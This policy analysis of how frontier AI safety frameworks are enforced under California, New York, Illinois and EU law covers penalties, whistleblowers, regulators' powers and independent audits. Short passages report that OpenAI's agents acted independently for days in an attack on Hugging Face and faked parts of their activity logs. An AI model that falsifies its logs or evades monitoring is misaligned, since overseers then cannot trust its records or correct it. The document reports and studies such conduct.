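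The public evidence isn't enough to determine whether OpenAI broke the law. OpenAI's reading may be correct, but its argument that the second condition was unmet looks weaker than its argument for the High classification. Good faith might not excuse a breach, because the California Legislature attached the good-faith exception to the rule against misleading statements, not to the duty to comply with a framework. The Act also doesn't specify how to interpret an ambiguous commitment. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but a framework isn't a contract, and a judge may hesitate to penalise a company under an unclear rule.

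The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. As of late November 2026, no enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex was publicly known. The suit Bonta filed that month concerns the attack on Hugging Face.

The attack revived the argument. In July, Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*, reported that the Midas Project's founder was asking where the safeguards were now, since the agents involved had worked independently for days. Those agents ran on later models, so the attack is weak evidence of what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February. Nolan also describes the safeguards as protection for large-scale internal use, which suggests a further condition an auditor would have to check.

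Several experts argued that the later models had even reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified suitable safeguards. The Midas Project's founder agreed but admitted that the wording was open to dispute. Whether a company had to stop work on its most advanced models could depend on the phrase "of all severity levels", which describes the exploits required by one route to the Critical level. Outsiders could not tell whether the flaws used against Hugging Face were severe enough.

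### Why vague promises are safer to make

Even a careful company will occasionally miss a precise commitment. Suppose a framework contains 40 of them, and each has a 2% chance of an accidental breach in a given year. If the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.98^40 ≈ 55%

With ten precise commitments, the chance of breaking at least one in a year falls to 18%. At $1 million per violation, the 40 commitments would cost the company at most $800,000 a year in fines on average (40 × 0.02 × $1 million), so the harm to its reputation would matter more than the fines. A lawyer reviewing a draft will therefore see a good reason to replace "will" with "may", and the Act does not reward the company for keeping "will".

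Companies were loosening their wording before Newsom signed the Act into law. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI had promised in February 2025 to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but by August wrote only that it "may notify" them. Google DeepMind had cited a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of dangerously fast AI progress, then changed the comparison to "historical rates". It also replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function". Liability under the Act therefore can't be the whole explanation for these changes, though the bill was already before the legislature.

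### Minimum content, technical standards and model clauses

A legislature or agency could set minimum content for frameworks. ARI (2026) wants Congress to hold every covered developer's framework to federal standards for adequacy, backed by independent assurance. A more modest rule would regulate only the form of a commitment. For each capability threshold, the framework would have to state every condition that triggers a safeguard, which safeguard is due, by when, and who decides. This rule would have forced OpenAI to write down whether autonomy was a second condition, though it would not have specified how to measure autonomy.

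The SaferAI scores give some idea of where regulators could feasibly require minimum content. A framework that combined the best practices of the twelve companies would score 54%, three times the median. It would score 75% in governance, against a median of 20%, so a regulator could write minimum rules on board oversight, audits and similar matters mostly by copying what some company has already promised. In risk analysis, it would score only 39%. No company has yet worked out how to write a numerical limit on risk well, so requiring one might lead companies to invent numbers.

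California would probably need a new statute for this. According to the California State Assembly, amendments to the bill removed a provision letting the Attorney General make certain adjustments by regulation, as well as a requirement for independent audits from 2030. Detailed rules may also favour companies that can afford large compliance teams. When OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen the Act, an expert quoted by Fortune (2026) suggested that the request might help the company by creating an obstacle for competitors. The Act's revenue threshold limits this problem by exempting small developers from writing a framework.

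Technical standards could define terms that companies now define for themselves, and the Act already requires developers to describe how they incorporate standards. Standards suit some subjects much better than others. In the SaferAI study, the best combined practice scores 74% on protecting model weights, where companies can borrow from ordinary cybersecurity, but only 40% on safeguards against misuse. A standard for long-range autonomy would have been premature in February 2026, when OpenAI had only indirect tests for it. Tests also change quickly. OpenAI revised or extended its hacking evaluations in at least four system cards between July 2025 and February 2026. It would be more useful for a standards body to specify how to report a test, including the number of attempts and the budget, than to specify which test to run.

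A regulator or nonprofit can publish model clauses for developers to adopt, as METR has done with its example framework. A clause for the OpenAI dispute might read: "If we treat a model as High in cybersecurity, including as a precaution, we will apply the safeguards in Annex B before release. We may omit them only if the model scores below the limit in Annex C for autonomy, and we will publish that score on the day of release." Once several companies use the same clause, a ruling on one of them clarifies what the others must do too, and readers can easily see which companies have changed the wording.

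But a company that fears liability can decline to use the model text, so it needs a reward for adopting it, and the obvious one is leniency. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, the penalty depends on the severity of the violation. The Attorney General could therefore announce that he will seek little or no penalty for a minor lapse if the developer had made a precise commitment and self-reported the lapse. An auditor could add pressure by publishing each company's share of untestable commitments. Northmere's 14 out of 60 would then count against it, which would give its lawyers a reason to keep the word "will" in some of its commitments.

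## What regulators can demand, inspect and punish

A precise commitment puts pressure on a developer only if an authority can detect a breach. The regimes differ much more in how authorities can do this than in what a framework must contain. None of the three state Acts gives an agency an express right to enter a developer's offices or test its models, whereas the European Commission can test a model and have it taken off the market.

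### What each authority receives and can require

| Authority | What arrives without asking | What it can demand | Inspection or testing | Rule-making | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports, internal-use summaries | Nothing more under the Act | None | Can accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's | None |
| California Department of Technology | Nothing | Nothing | None | None; recommends new definitions | None |
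| California Attorney General | Whistleblower reports | Documents, written answers and testimony, under general powers | Records, under the same powers | None under the Act | Can sue for up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | Incident reports, internal-use summaries, disclosure statements | Whatever its disclosure form and its rules require | None in the Act | Yes | $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure |
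| Illinois emergency agency | The same as New York, plus a redacted audit report | The audit report, with redactions | None in the Act | No general power in the Act | $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure |
| Illinois Attorney General | Incident reports, redacted audit report | The audit report, with redactions | None in the Act | None in the Act | Can sue for up to $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
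| European Commission's AI Office | Frameworks, model reports and incident reports from signatories of the EU Code | Documents and information | Can evaluate a model itself or through experts | The Commission can set common rules if a code is inadequate | Fines of up to 3% of turnover; can restrict or withdraw a model |

California divides its powers awkwardly between the Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' reports, and the Attorney General, who can sue. If a developer sends the office a three-line incident report, the office can ask for more, but the Act doesn't require the developer to answer. The Act lets the office forward incident reports but not internal-use summaries, so officials who might notice a weak summary have no express route for sending it to the Attorney General.

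New York's office has more leverage over developers. A one-line entry in a framework is easier to challenge in New York, where the developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, than in California, which asks only how it "approaches" them. The New York office must also consider forwarding both incident reports and internal-use summaries to the state's Attorney General. A developer needs the office's agreement to send summaries less often than every quarter. Current guidance sets quarterly deadlines, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

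The New York State Senate also barred large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The requirement resembles a licence, except that the Act gives no ground for refusing a complete statement. The office's power to make rules is probably more important. The office can use it to require developers to submit their frameworks or to supply information after an incident. The clause granting this power mostly concerns reporting and publication, so a developer could challenge a rule that set a minimum level of safety. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that Governor Hochul said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". Requiring such safeguards would probably take a new statute.

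In Illinois, a developer may redact its yearly audit report even when the agency or the Attorney General asks for it. But the General Assembly exempted "any unredacted version" in the state's possession from public-records requests, which suggests it expected officials to get one by other means, such as a subpoena.

The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which its AI Office carries out, took effect on 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a provider to supply documents and information. If these are not enough to assess compliance, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts. Under Article 93, it can then require safeguards or restrict, withdraw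 or recall the model. Signatories of the EU Code also give the AI Office their frameworks without the redactions they make for the public. No California agency routinely receives such versions.

### Staff, budgets and enforcement so far

California planned a small operation. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) records that the Governor proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for the Office of Emergency Services, an agency of 1,914 positions, to run its reporting system. He also proposed eight positions and $2.2 million for the Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads. On 5 March committee staff recommended holding both requests open, so these figures show what the administration thought it needed and may differ from what it received.

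If ten large developers each filed a summary every quarter, two people could carefully read all 40 in a year, but they could hardly check the claims, even if the Act let them ask for the evidence.

The California Department of Justice estimated that it would need eight staff under an earlier draft of the bill, which also required it to review incident reports. The California Legislature's analysis of that draft lists these staff as attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries. The Office of Emergency Services now reviews the reports, which may leave the department more time for investigations. Attorney General Bonta is also building in-house expertise through a programme on AI oversight and accountability, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*.

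New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) got its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, in September 2026. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that existing financial-services staff were already working on the law and that more hires would follow. Large developers pay the office's costs in proportionate shares, so its budget depends less on the state legislature than California's does. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

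New York is also building some capacity to test models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes a new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review frameworks. The Act does not require developers to give the centre their models, so the centre could test a released model as any customer can, but would need the developer's consent to test one used only internally.

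States could make up for small staffs by sharing the safety reports they receive. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes sharing confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would help most if it let one state notice that a developer had described the same model differently to another state.

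There has been little enforcement to judge these laws by. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force. Bonta's suit against OpenAI relies on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, not on the California Act. The Commission made information requests in August 2026, the month its powers began, but such requests do not mean it has found a breach.

### A skipped trial in California

Suppose Northmere AI, the invented company from earlier sections, commits to this in its framework: "Before release, outside biologists will complete a two-week trial of the model, and the safety committee will review the results." Northmere stops the trial after four days and releases the model, N-5, on 3 May. The company writes in its transparency report, "We completed the assessments in our framework."

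Nothing Northmere must send the state would reveal this. Nobody was hurt and the model deceived nobody, so there is no critical safety incident to report. The next internal-use summary covers a different risk. The Attorney General would have to hear about it from an employee or a journalist, or notice that the transparency report gives no results for the trial.

Once the Attorney General suspects a violation, he has much stronger powers than the Act provides. Sections 11180 to 11191 of California's Government Code let the head of a state department, in this case the Attorney General, investigate violations within the department's jurisdiction before filing a suit. He can demand documents, put written questions to the company and take testimony under oath. If Northmere refuses, he can ask a court to order compliance. The court would consider whether he has authority to investigate, whether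 the demand is specific enough and whether the material is reasonably relevant. He would not have to prove a violation first.

For N-5, he would request the contract with the biologists, their invoices, the trial log, the committee's minutes and the messages sent in the days before launch. Northmere may have few of these, because the Act requires it to keep the unredacted versions of published documents but not its test records. But the biologists would have their own copies, which he could also subpoena.

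He would not need the model, since the dispute is about whether a trial finished. If the case depended on what N-5 can do, his power to get access to it would be less clear. His investigative powers extend to "tangible things", but running new experiments on a company's model goes well beyond reading its files. After he files suit, California's civil discovery rules allow a party to inspect and test material the other side holds, though Northmere would probably fight over the security conditions.

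To win a penalty for breaking the framework, the Attorney General would have to show that it was more likely than not that:

- Northmere was a large frontier developer, and N-5 was a frontier model;
- the framework in force before 3 May contained the commitment;
- Northmere did not complete the trial, and no exception in the text applied.

He would not have to show that N-5 was dangerous or that anyone at Northmere meant to break the rule. If he decided not to sue, nobody else could recover the penalty. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) confirms that the Act does not let private parties sue for non-compliance.

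### False and misleading statements

Northmere's transparency report creates a second possible violation. The California Act bans every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. It also bans large frontier developers from making such statements about following their frameworks. New York and Illinois have the same bans.

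A statement can mislead without being false. If Northmere had written "outside biologists tested N-5 before release", the statement would be true, but most readers would assume that the tests had finished. The bans also cover the confidential summaries, because they aren't limited to published documents. A company could be liable if it tells the state that its internal risk is low while holding an assessment that the risk is high, even though the Act sets almost no requirements for what the summary must contain.

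The Act does not define "materially". The word would presumably exclude errors too small to change a reasonable reader's judgment of the risk, such as giving the trial's start date as 18 April when it began on the 19th.

The bans do not apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was also reasonable in the circumstances. If the employee who wrote the report had checked a tracking system that wrongly marked the trial as complete, Northmere would have a good defence, although it would still have broken the framework itself. If the employee had sincerely assumed that the trial was finished without checking, the statement would be in good faith but arguably not reasonable.

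The good-faith exception is sensible for forecasts. A developer might honestly conclude that a model can't help to build a weapon and be wrong, and punishing that mistake would discourage developers from publishing any conclusion. But the exception gives companies a reason not to look too closely, since someone who never saw the trial log can more easily claim good faith. Investigators would need to ask what the company's normal checks were and whether anyone had bypassed them.

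The Act does not deal with statements that become false. If Northmere discovers the error in June and leaves the report on its website, the Attorney General could argue that the report continues to mislead readers each day it stays up, and that Northmere has not acted in good faith since the discovery. Northmere could answer that it made the statement only once, in May. Correcting the report promptly, with a dated note, would avoid the argument.

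### Who is protected for reporting a danger

In the Northmere case, the state's most likely source of information is an employee. California specially protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the Act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

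The Northmere scientist who supervised the trial is clearly covered. The product manager whom executives told to launch N-5 anyway probably isn't, unless managing that risk is part of the job. The outside biologists aren't employees, and the final text doesn't cover contractors, though an earlier draft of the bill did. The definition also doesn't mention former employees.

Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which the Act expressly preserves. That law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of a statute. The product manager could therefore report the unfinished trial, because breaking the framework breaks the Act. But if Northmere had never promised a trial and the manager only believed that N-5 was dangerous, there might be no violation to report. A vague framework can therefore leave ordinary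 employees with less protection and the state with less to enforce.

The special protection also depends on whom the employee tells. It covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate. It does not cover reports to journalists, outside evaluators such as METR, or even the Office of Emergency Services, whereas Illinois does cover reports to its emergency agency.

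A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that their report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues and award legal fees to an employee who wins. The Illinois General Assembly copied the ban on retaliation but not these procedural advantages, leaving employees to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

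Large developers in both states must also run an anonymous internal channel for reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in the report. Starting on 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish anonymised information each year about the reports he has reviewed.

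New York's Act has no whistleblower section, but section 740 of the state's Labor Law already protects employees, former employees and individual contractors who report a violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, to a supervisor or public body. This general law may protect more people than California's AI-specific whistleblower rules do. The EU's whistleblower directive also covers contractors and former staff, and the AI Act applies it to reports of AI Act violations.

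### What a violation could cost

For a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover, the largest EU fine is:

0.03 × $20 billion = $600 million

The European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its annual turnover, which is about 11 days' worth, or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, or about 26 minutes of turnover for a company with $20 billion a year. The Commission can impose its fines for breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, refusing access for an evaluation, or giving misleading answers to a request for information. It must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

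A developer can easily gain more than $1 million from a breach. Suppose N-5 will bring in a tenth of a $20 billion turnover, and skipping the trial lets Northmere release it 30 days earlier. The extra revenue is:

0.10 × $20 billion × 30 / 365 ≈ $164 million

A single California penalty would not deter Northmere even if it were certain to get caught. The EU maximum would outweigh the gain if the chance of incurring it were above about 27% (164 / 600). This comparison overstates the gain, because it counts revenue instead of profit and some customers would have bought the model a month later anyway. It also leaves out damage to the company's reputation. But it overstates the EU deterrent too, because regulators rarely impose the maximum.

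The comparison also depends on how a court counts violations, which none of the three state Acts explains. Suppose Northmere breaks three commitments:

| Method of counting | Violations | California maximum | New York or Illinois maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One release, counted as a whole | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Each commitment in that release | 3 | $3 million | $7 million |
| Each commitment in each of four releases | 12 | $12 million | $34 million |
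| Each commitment on each of 90 days | 270 | $270 million | $808 million |

The figures in the last column hold only if every violation after the first counts as "subsequent" and carries the $3 million maximum. A developer would argue that the higher amount applies only after a court has found a first violation. On that reading, the 12 violations in the third row would cost at most $12 million.

Counting each broken commitment as a separate violation seems the most natural reading, since an auditor would test each commitment separately. Counting each day as a separate violation is harder to defend, because New York and Illinois set an explicit daily penalty for missing disclosure statements and could have done the same for frameworks, but did not. In California, the penalty must also depend on the severity of the violation, which gives a judge a reason not to multiply the penalty for a minor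 lapse.

The Unfair Competition Law, a general California statute, may be a greater threat to developers than the Act. It allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts have sometimes counted very large numbers of violations. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties under that law and a related advertising statute, at $1,250 for each of some 240,000 deceptive communications. If Northmere had emailed its false claim about N-5 to 300,000 customers, the theoretical maximum penalty would be $750 million. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a court can also order a company to stop an unlawful practice, a remedy the Act doesn't mention.

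Northmere would argue that the Act's $1 million limit should prevail over a general statute. The California Legislature weakened that argument by providing that the Act does not limit remedies under existing law. Even so, multiplying the penalty works for misleading messages to customers but not for a trial that a company quietly skipped.

### How federal law could remove these powers

Congress can override a state law by saying so in a statute, or by passing a statute that makes it impossible to comply with both laws. A federal agency can sometimes do the same with a valid regulation. The President can't repeal a state statute by executive order, but he can direct federal lawyers to challenge it. His order of 11 December 2025 created a task force in the US Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order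 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Senator Wiener responded that it is absurd for Washington to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do nothing too, and that he thought his own law would make a good national standard.

Congress had passed no such statute by late November 2026. The exact wording of a ban like the one first proposed in the FRONTIER Act would determine how it affected enforcement. Such a ban could end California's power to penalise developers for breaking their frameworks but leave the Unfair Competition Law in place. In that case, a suit like Bonta's against OpenAI might survive even though a claim under California's Act would not. Congress could also adopt California's rules as federal law and give only a federal agency the power to enforce them.

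The states allow federal rules to replace their own in one area, incident reporting. California and New York may let developers meet an equivalent or stricter federal standard instead of the state's. A developer that chose this option and then broke the federal standard would violate state law. New York would still receive copies of the reports. Illinois would accept a federal standard only if that standard also required independent audits.

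California's Act also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal government entity. Even if Congress passed no law, a company whose defence contract forbade it to disclose anything about a model could argue that it need not send California an internal-use summary for that model.

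## Carrying out an independent audit

An auditor who compared Northmere's framework with its records would probably have found the unfinished trial of N-5 without an employee having to report it. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois went further than California and New York by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

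### What the Illinois Act requires

The audit duty in section 10(d) of the Illinois Act starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. A company that becomes large on 1 January 2029 would have to follow its framework from that day but would not need an auditor until 1 April. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit. The framework duty also starts on 1 January 2028, so an auditor hired that day would have no past compliance to examine, and the first reports may not appear until 2029.

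The auditor checks compliance with section 10, which contains the rules on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the audit need not cover them. However, a framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, and the auditor must check whether the developer did what it described.

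An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could probably qualify by bringing in specialists. The Act gives no state body the power to approve auditors in advance or to disqualify bad ones.

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make any payment depend on the audit's results. These rules exclude an auditor that owns shares in the developer and forbid a bonus for a favourable report. But an auditor could earn 60% of its income from one developer's audit fees, or audit the same company for 20 years. The Act doesn't specify whether a large consulting contract counts as a financial interest.

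The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking, copying and removal. The Act does not mention interviews with staff or access to the models themselves. An auditor could argue that a model is one of the "materials", but settling both points in the contract would be safer.

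The audit report must include:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff are responsible for compliance and have the power to ensure it;
- the audit's methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed;
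- the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest, and how the auditor manages such conflicts;
- the lead auditor's signature.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. According to the Illinois General Assembly's enrolled text, which became law, the state's emergency agency and Attorney General also get only a redacted copy, even if they request the report. The developer therefore decides, at least at first, how much of the report the state can read.

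The auditor can reduce this problem by stating the findings in the main text without revealing secrets and putting the sensitive evidence in an annex. The contract could also let the auditor publish a statement on whether the redactions hide anything important, as METR did after reading one of Anthropic's risk reports in full.

### Gathering the evidence

Suppose Northmere hires an auditor to examine its compliance during 2028, and the auditor has already turned the framework into criteria. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sorts the evidence into four kinds. Structural evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes, shows how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural evidence includes internal reports and approval emails. Operational evidence comes from talking to staff and watching them work, and technical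 evidence comes from logs, test results and the models. An auditor with only structural evidence could confirm that Northmere has a safety committee, but probably not that the committee has ever delayed a release.

The auditor can start with decision records, sorting the documents for each release by date and comparing those written by different people. For N-5, an invoice for four days of laboratory work would contradict a transparency report in which the developer claimed to have completed a two-week trial.

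Interviews can reveal what nobody wrote down. The auditor should interview junior staff alone, because Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may stay silent if they fear retaliation or don't expect anything to change. Asking what happened the last time a test ran late is likely to produce a more useful answer than asking whether they follow the framework. The Illinois Act's whistleblower section does not protect an employee who reports a violation only to an auditor.

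Logs record what people and models did on the company's systems. The auditor should watch an engineer extract them, because an edited file may look like a complete one. Even a complete log may be false if a model could write to it. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs during the attack on Hugging Face. An auditor should therefore compare any log that a model could write to with records that the model could not change, such as network traffic captured on a separate machine.

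To check the developer's evaluations, the auditor can rerun some of them on the same version of the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends also checking statistically that this is the version customers use. A rerun can expose a developer that reported only its best results, but scores also vary by chance. If Northmere reported 30 successes in 100 attempts and the auditor gets 38, chance could easily explain the gap. The auditor should decide before the rerun how large a gap would need an explanation.

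To test a filter, the auditor needs permission to send very large numbers of requests and to switch other safeguards off. To test account bans, the auditor needs ordinary accounts that the review team doesn't know about, since it might treat an auditor's accounts differently. Senior managers should approve this test in writing because it will break the company's terms of use. The auditor can also stage an incident and time how long the news takes to reach the person who decides whether to report it.

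Careful testing can mislead if the auditor examines the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company may have a well-protected public model and a much riskier internal one. It may also guard its customer-facing service well but leave the machines that store the weights exposed. The auditor should therefore start by listing every model and system, then spend the most time on those that could do the most harm.

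### How many records to examine

Northmere's framework requires a second person to approve every request for access to model weights, and the company handled 4,000 requests in 2028. The auditor takes a random sample. If 5% of the requests broke the rule, the chance that 59 random records include at least one breach is:

1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 95%

A clean sample of 59 is therefore good evidence that fewer than about 5% of requests broke the rule, but much weaker evidence that none did. If 1% of requests (40) broke it, the auditor would miss all of them more than half the time (0.99^59 ≈ 55%). To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor would need to check 299 records.

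For access to weights, 1% is far too many because a thief may need only one improper approval. The auditor should have software check all 4,000 requests for missing approvals and use the random sample for questions that need judgement, such as whether the approver had a good reason to agree.

If the auditor finds one breach among the 59 records, the best estimate of the breach rate is 1.7%, but the true rate could be as high as about 9%. The auditor can't know whether the breach was an isolated mistake, as Northmere might claim, without finding the cause and examining more records.

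The auditor should choose which records to check only after Northmere has handed over the full list, so that nobody can tidy up those records beforehand. Staff sometimes create an approval after the event, so the auditor should also check when the system recorded each approval.

An auditor must examine every release decision because there are too few to sample reliably. Suppose Northmere released four models and broke its framework for one. An auditor who examined two releases at random would miss the breach half the time. If the auditor mixed the four decisions with the 4,000 access requests, a random sample of 59 would include the faulty release only about 1.5% of the time. The auditor must also examine all other rare but important records, such as decisions that a model has not reached a threshold, uses of an exception and changes to the framework.

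### Judging substantial compliance

The Illinois Act doesn't define "substantially complied" or "material deviations". In the earlier example, Northmere met 41 of the 43 commitments that applied and could be tested. Suppose one breach was sending the board a report five days late and the other was stopping the expert trial early. The trial may have been the main evidence that the model was safe to release, so Northmere might not have substantially complied even though it met 95% of these commitments.

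A better test is to treat a breach as material if it could have changed a decision about risk. By that test, the late report is minor and the unfinished trial is material. The auditor should also give a verdict on each commitment, since a single overall verdict would hide the difference between the two breaches. The Act requires an overall finding but does not forbid more detail.

To assess internal controls, the auditor examines whether the company's procedures make compliance likely. A simple control for Northmere would be release software that blocks publication of a model until the safety committee has signed. Homewood and colleagues suggest listing several controls for each objective. For example, to keep a safety case accurate after release, a developer could appoint two people to monitor it and review the threats every quarter. The auditor would then check whether each control could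 catch a problem and whether staff used it.

This assessment can identify a weakness before it leads to a breach. If a sales director can overrule the chief safety officer without leaving a record, Northmere may have complied in 2028 only by luck. But a company can satisfy a long list of controls without reducing its risk much. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that controls can be costly and may be too rigid to address new dangers.

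An unfavourable report does not trigger an automatic penalty, and the developer does not have to follow its recommendations. But the report gives the Illinois Attorney General a lead that California's Attorney General would have to find elsewhere.

### How much confidence an audit can give

An "independent audit" could mean a few weeks of tests or several years of continuous inspection. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels so readers can tell how much an audit should reassure them. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

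| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in documents | Practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months; internal records, staff interviews and partial access to how the models work | Careless practice; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
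| 3. High | Years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that also defeats the auditor's monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; checks on the computing hardware and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

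In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered only the first level achievable. They expected the second to become feasible by mid-2026 and recommended it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought the third and fourth might be possible in 2027 if companies and others soon invested heavily in the necessary tools.

The Illinois Act doesn't specify a level. Its requirements for unredacted documents and a detailed assessment of controls suggest something like the second level, but an auditor who relied mainly on documents and managers' statements might satisfy the wording with work closer to the first. Readers of an audit report should therefore read its methods section before its verdict. An audit at either of the first two levels can't reliably expose a company that sets out to deceive its auditor.

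### Missing standards and too few auditors

The Act requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the standards for auditing financial statements. They cover how to plan an audit, gather evidence and document the work, but they don't specify how many hours of attempted attacks are enough to test a filter.

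Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria for auditing frontier AI that were detailed enough to use. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations founded in December 2025, has issued a first standard, AEF-1. It covers topics such as conflicts of interest and the terms on which evaluators work. But two competent auditors could follow it and still disagree about whether Northmere substantially complied. A developer could then hire whichever auditor it expected to be more lenient.

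Qualified people are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated that the nonprofits and government institutes that specialise in testing frontier AI for safety had only a few hundred full-time staff. METR had between 21 and 50, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. If ten developers each needed eight specialists for six months, the yearly demand would be:

10 × 8 × 0.5 = 40 years of work

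This is about 13% of what 300 people can do in a year, which looks manageable, but some of these people work for governments and others already test the same developers' models. The audit covers statements in the transparency report about outside evaluators, so an organisation that tested N-5 before release and then became Northmere's auditor would have to judge its own work.

Large accounting firms have many more staff than specialist AI evaluators and plenty of experience with compliance audits and confidential documents. However, Homewood and colleagues rate their knowledge of frontier AI as low. They rate the specialist evaluators as having strong technical knowledge but no experience of compliance reviews. The obvious solution is to pair the two and make one firm responsible for the whole audit, so that neither can blame the other for a missed breach. The Illinois requirement for a lead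 auditor's signature should help.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from a field experiment on industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants had to hire and pay private firms to audit their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to study 473 plants over two years. They randomly placed about half the plants in a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

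- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average, often less than an honest audit would have cost.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were more accurate earned more.

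Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that emissions were within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The problem was worse for particulates (airborne dust and soot). *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that 59% of plants broke the particulate limit, but standard audits identified only 7%.

The new system made auditors 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant, a drop of 23 percentage points. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the largest reductions were at the dirtiest plants.

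Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the old incentives, rather than a few dishonest firms, caused most of the false reports. The old system also had safeguards. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could disqualify those that cheated, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The Illinois Act has none of these rules, but it does forbid payment that depends on the result, which should prevent the crudest form of the problem.

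Gujarat later adopted most of the new system. According to 3ie (2019), which supports evaluations of development programmes, the regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015.

The same conflict of interest exists in Illinois. A developer chooses its auditor, pays it and can replace it the following year, so an auditor that reports a serious breach may lose the client. But Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors. They also tested all four changes together, so the experiment can't show how well random assignment would work on its own.

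AI audits would be harder to recheck than chimney measurements. Two teams that measure the same chimney ten days apart should get similar readings, but two auditors can disagree in good faith about whether Northmere's safety committee had good enough reasons for a release. A second auditor could recheck dates, signatures and test scores, which would cover many of the actions a developer promised but few of its judgements.

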